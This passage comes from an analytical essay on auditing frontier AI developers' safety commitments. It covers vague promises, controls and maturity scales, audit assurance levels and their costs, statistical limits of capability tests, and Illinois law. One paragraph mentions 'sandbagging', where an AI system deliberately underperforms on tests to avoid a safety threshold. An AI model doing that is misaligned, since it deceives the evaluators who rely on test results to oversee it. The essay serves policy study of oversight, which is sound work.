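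In the 2025 version of its framework that Homewood and colleagues quote, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions about a model's capabilities and safeguards, a commitment that no conduct could breach. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative". Some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, defined acceptable risk partly by comparison with what competitors had already released. An auditor of one company would need evidence about another company's model, and a competitor's reckless release could turn a breach into compliance.

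A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. Illinois requires it to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. An auditor could confirm that the developer published the justification on time, but the Act sets no standard that the justification must meet. A developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why, and remain compliant.

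Homewood and colleagues propose replacing optional wording with "if-then" commitments, which state what the company will do under a specified condition. They would also have reviewers list every commitment that was too vague to assess. Making this list would take little work and would expose a developer that says it "may test models", provided that the list is public. The list wouldn't show whether a clear commitment was strict enough, so somebody also has to review adequacy. The opinions on compliance and adequacy should appear separately so that readers don't mistake a definite finding on compliance for a finding on risk.

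### From promises to controls

A reviewer can apply a framework's own words, but Homewood and colleagues expect this to leave a lot open to interpretation. Their main alternative is to break each commitment into objectives and then into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer marks as implemented or not. They illustrate this with the objective that a safety case stays accurate after the model's release. Five controls support it:

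- two staff members have the job of monitoring the safety case
- engineers on call have a procedure for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback
- the company reviews possible threats every quarter
- staff meet to discuss the safety case after each release

Two reviewers would probably agree on all five controls. But none requires anyone to compare the safety case with the model's actual behavior. The monitors could attend every meeting and still leave a false statement in the safety case for a year. A sixth control could require them to recheck a sample of its factual claims each quarter and record the errors, which would come much closer to the objective.

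The reviewer tests only a random selection of controls. If a company has implemented four of the five and the reviewer picks three, the reviewer has a 40% chance of missing the unimplemented one. Sampling makes sense for thousands of similar events, such as messages in a hospital's log, but it is much riskier for a handful of different controls, any of which may be essential.

Reviewers can also grade companies on how mature their processes are, from 1 (reactive) to 5 (optimised). Homewood and colleagues apply this kind of scale to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 3, a common target, the company describes its forecasting process fully and uses the forecasts in its decisions. The forecasts have to be accurate only at level 5. A reviewer can check accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome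 (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A company that gave an 80% chance to something that then happened scores 0.04 on that forecast, and one that gave it 30% scores 0.49. A company could therefore reach the usual target with a well-documented process that produces bad forecasts, even though accuracy is one of the few things on the scale that anyone can calculate exactly. However, a company may make only a few such forecasts a year, too few to separate skill from luck.

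### One commitment rewritten as criteria

The first promise on the Accord's December list is to "form an internal team to monitor model safety". A drafter has to add a lot of detail to make this promise auditable, and the criteria below are one way to do it.

| Words in the promise | Possible criterion | How the auditor would check | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Form" | A document dated no later than 31 December 2026 creates the team and names its members | Read the document | Observable |
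| "Team" | At least five people spend most of their working time on it | Compare staff records with interviews | Verifiable |
| "Internal" | All members are employees, and none reports to a manager responsible for releasing models | Check contracts and reporting lines | Verifiable |
| "Monitor" | The team recorded a review of every model before its release and before extensive internal use | Match the reviews against release and usage logs | Verifiable |
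| "Monitor" | The team has the access, skill and authority to catch a serious problem and act on it | Interview staff; examine past disputes over releases | Judgement |
| "Model safety" | The team's list of risks omits nothing important | Compare it with outside experts' lists | Judgement |

A company could keep the original promise by naming two part-time employees on 30 December. The stricter criteria rule this out, but the company never agreed to employ five people or to separate them from the release managers. An auditor who applied those conditions would be enforcing the drafter's preferences. Five is also an arbitrary number that someone would have to defend.

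An auditor could measure part of the team's skill by hiding 20 records of dangerous model behaviour among the logs it reviews and counting how many the team finds. If the team found 12, two auditors would agree on that number, but they might still disagree about whether 12 is enough or whether the hidden records were easier to spot than real ones. Even so, a reader would learn more from a result of 12 out of 20 than from an opinion that the team was effective.

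Authority is harder to test because it may leave no evidence. If the team has never delayed a release, the models may all have been ready, or the team may have known that nobody would listen. Illinois auditors will have the same problem when they assess whether senior staff are "empowered". Interviews can help, although Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back for fear of retaliation, or because their pay depends on the company's success.

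### How much an auditor could rule out

Even the best criteria are of little use if the developer can mislead the auditor about the facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by grading audits on how much deception and error they could detect. Some of its authors stand to gain work from the proposal. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and some of the others work for organisations that test AI systems or sell assurance.

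| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks; use of the model through a software interface, plus some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
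| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, internal records and staff | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Faults in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
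| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal, published in January 2026, recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimated that level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

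The example conclusions are good models for real reports because each specifies what the auditor did and nothing more. Both halves of the level 2 conclusion are verifiable, and a second auditor with the same access should reach the same result. However, the scale measures confidence in the facts, not the importance of what the auditor checked, so a level 4 auditor could be almost certain that a developer had kept a promise that was worthless.

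Illinois law does not require any particular level. Its access rules would allow much of the work at level 2, but a developer could argue that reading documents is all that is "reasonably necessary". The maximum fine for a first violation is about equal to the estimated cost of a level 2 audit. A developer that cared only about the direct cost would have little reason to pay for one, though a damaging report or repeated fines could change that.

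*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends setting criteria in advance, but also letting auditors choose their own measures and widen their inquiry as problems emerge. These aims conflict if auditors' choices depend on what they find. Pre-registration, a practice borrowed from science, partly reconciles them. Before seeing any results, the auditor records the questions, the measures and what will count as success, so nobody can change the pass mark afterwards. Two developers' audits may still use different measures, which would prevent readers from comparing them.

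Conclusions also go out of date, for example when a developer changes a model's safety filter a month after the audit. The proposal would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and safety settings, and withdraw the conclusion automatically when they change. This suits definite criteria well, because software can detect a new version. The proposal leaves matters like safety culture to periodic reviews, because software can't as easily detect that staff have stopped taking warnings seriously.

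### Why a clean test may settle very little

Auditors who want evidence about risk, and not only about procedure, usually turn to tests of what a model can do. Suppose an auditor asks a model 200 times to carry out a dangerous hacking task, and it fails every time. If the model's true success rate is 1%, there is still a 13% chance that it would fail all 200 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts without a success, assuming the attempts are independent.

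More attempts reduce only random error. An attacker may write better prompts than the auditor, connect the model to better tools or remove its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors test versions without safeguards when they estimate the worst case. It also warns of "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately underperforms to avoid triggering a safety threshold, and of tests that measure the wrong thing. For example, a model could do badly on a written biology exam and still give useful help in a laboratory.

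Test results are therefore lopsided as evidence.

| Claim | What a test can establish |
|---|---|
| The model can carry out a dangerous task | One recorded success that others can reproduce is enough |
| The model cannot carry out the task | Failures count only against the methods the auditor tried |
| A safeguard blocks misuse | One reliable way around it disproves the claim; finding none proves little if the auditor did not try hard |
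| The remaining risk is acceptable | No test can establish this, because it also depends on who might misuse the model, how much harm they could do and how much risk people will accept |

Tests can also become too easy. If a model solves 98 of the 100 hardest tasks in a test, the score shows that it is very capable but not how much further its abilities go. If the developer's next threshold lies beyond those tasks, an auditor cannot determine from test scores whether the model has crossed it until someone builds a harder test. This will happen more often if models improve faster.

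This weakens if-then commitments, which otherwise make good criteria. For example, a developer might promise that "if a model can help a novice build a biological weapon, we will apply stronger safeguards before release". An auditor can check whether the safeguards were in place. But if a weak test misses the ability, the developer complies without applying stronger safeguards, and every auditor who reruns the same test will agree with the developer. A better criterion would make the safeguards the default and let the developer drop them only after positive evidence that they are unnecessary. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, a choice that New York's rules left open. It would also delay some harmless models, because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

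### Starting with imperfect criteria

The weaknesses of both criteria and tests might seem a reason to delay setting criteria. Box-ticking is a familiar danger, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that standards tend to change over years, while models change within months. Criteria set early could therefore become outdated before they are revised.

A very light review could be worse than none. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm consults sources such as organisation charts and board minutes and applies the framework as written. The company then announces that a review took place, without giving the result. Some readers would assume that the company had passed.

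The alternative to an imperfect audit is usually relying on the developer's own claims. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit, and argue that outsiders can find breaches that a company has overlooked. The most useful early criteria would concern facts that the developer cannot easily dispute, such as whether it ran the promised tests before release and whether the released model is the one it tested. FTI's audit of X showed that an auditor can reach a well-supported negative conclusion from missing steps alone. A developer that skipped its own biological weapons test has failed in an important way, even if a clean result would have proved little.

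The case for starting now is strongest if auditors publish a list of what they could not assess and avoid calling a developer "safe", and if someone other than the developer revises the criteria. Illinois will have a chance to make such revisions from January 2029, when its emergency management agency must begin reporting every year on frontier AI and recommending any changes to the Act. The first audits may be available by then. The agency would learn most if a few developers had let two firms audit the same evidence separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes measuring whether auditors agree in this way. Illinois's limits on copying need not prevent this, because the second team could examine the records on the developer's premises.
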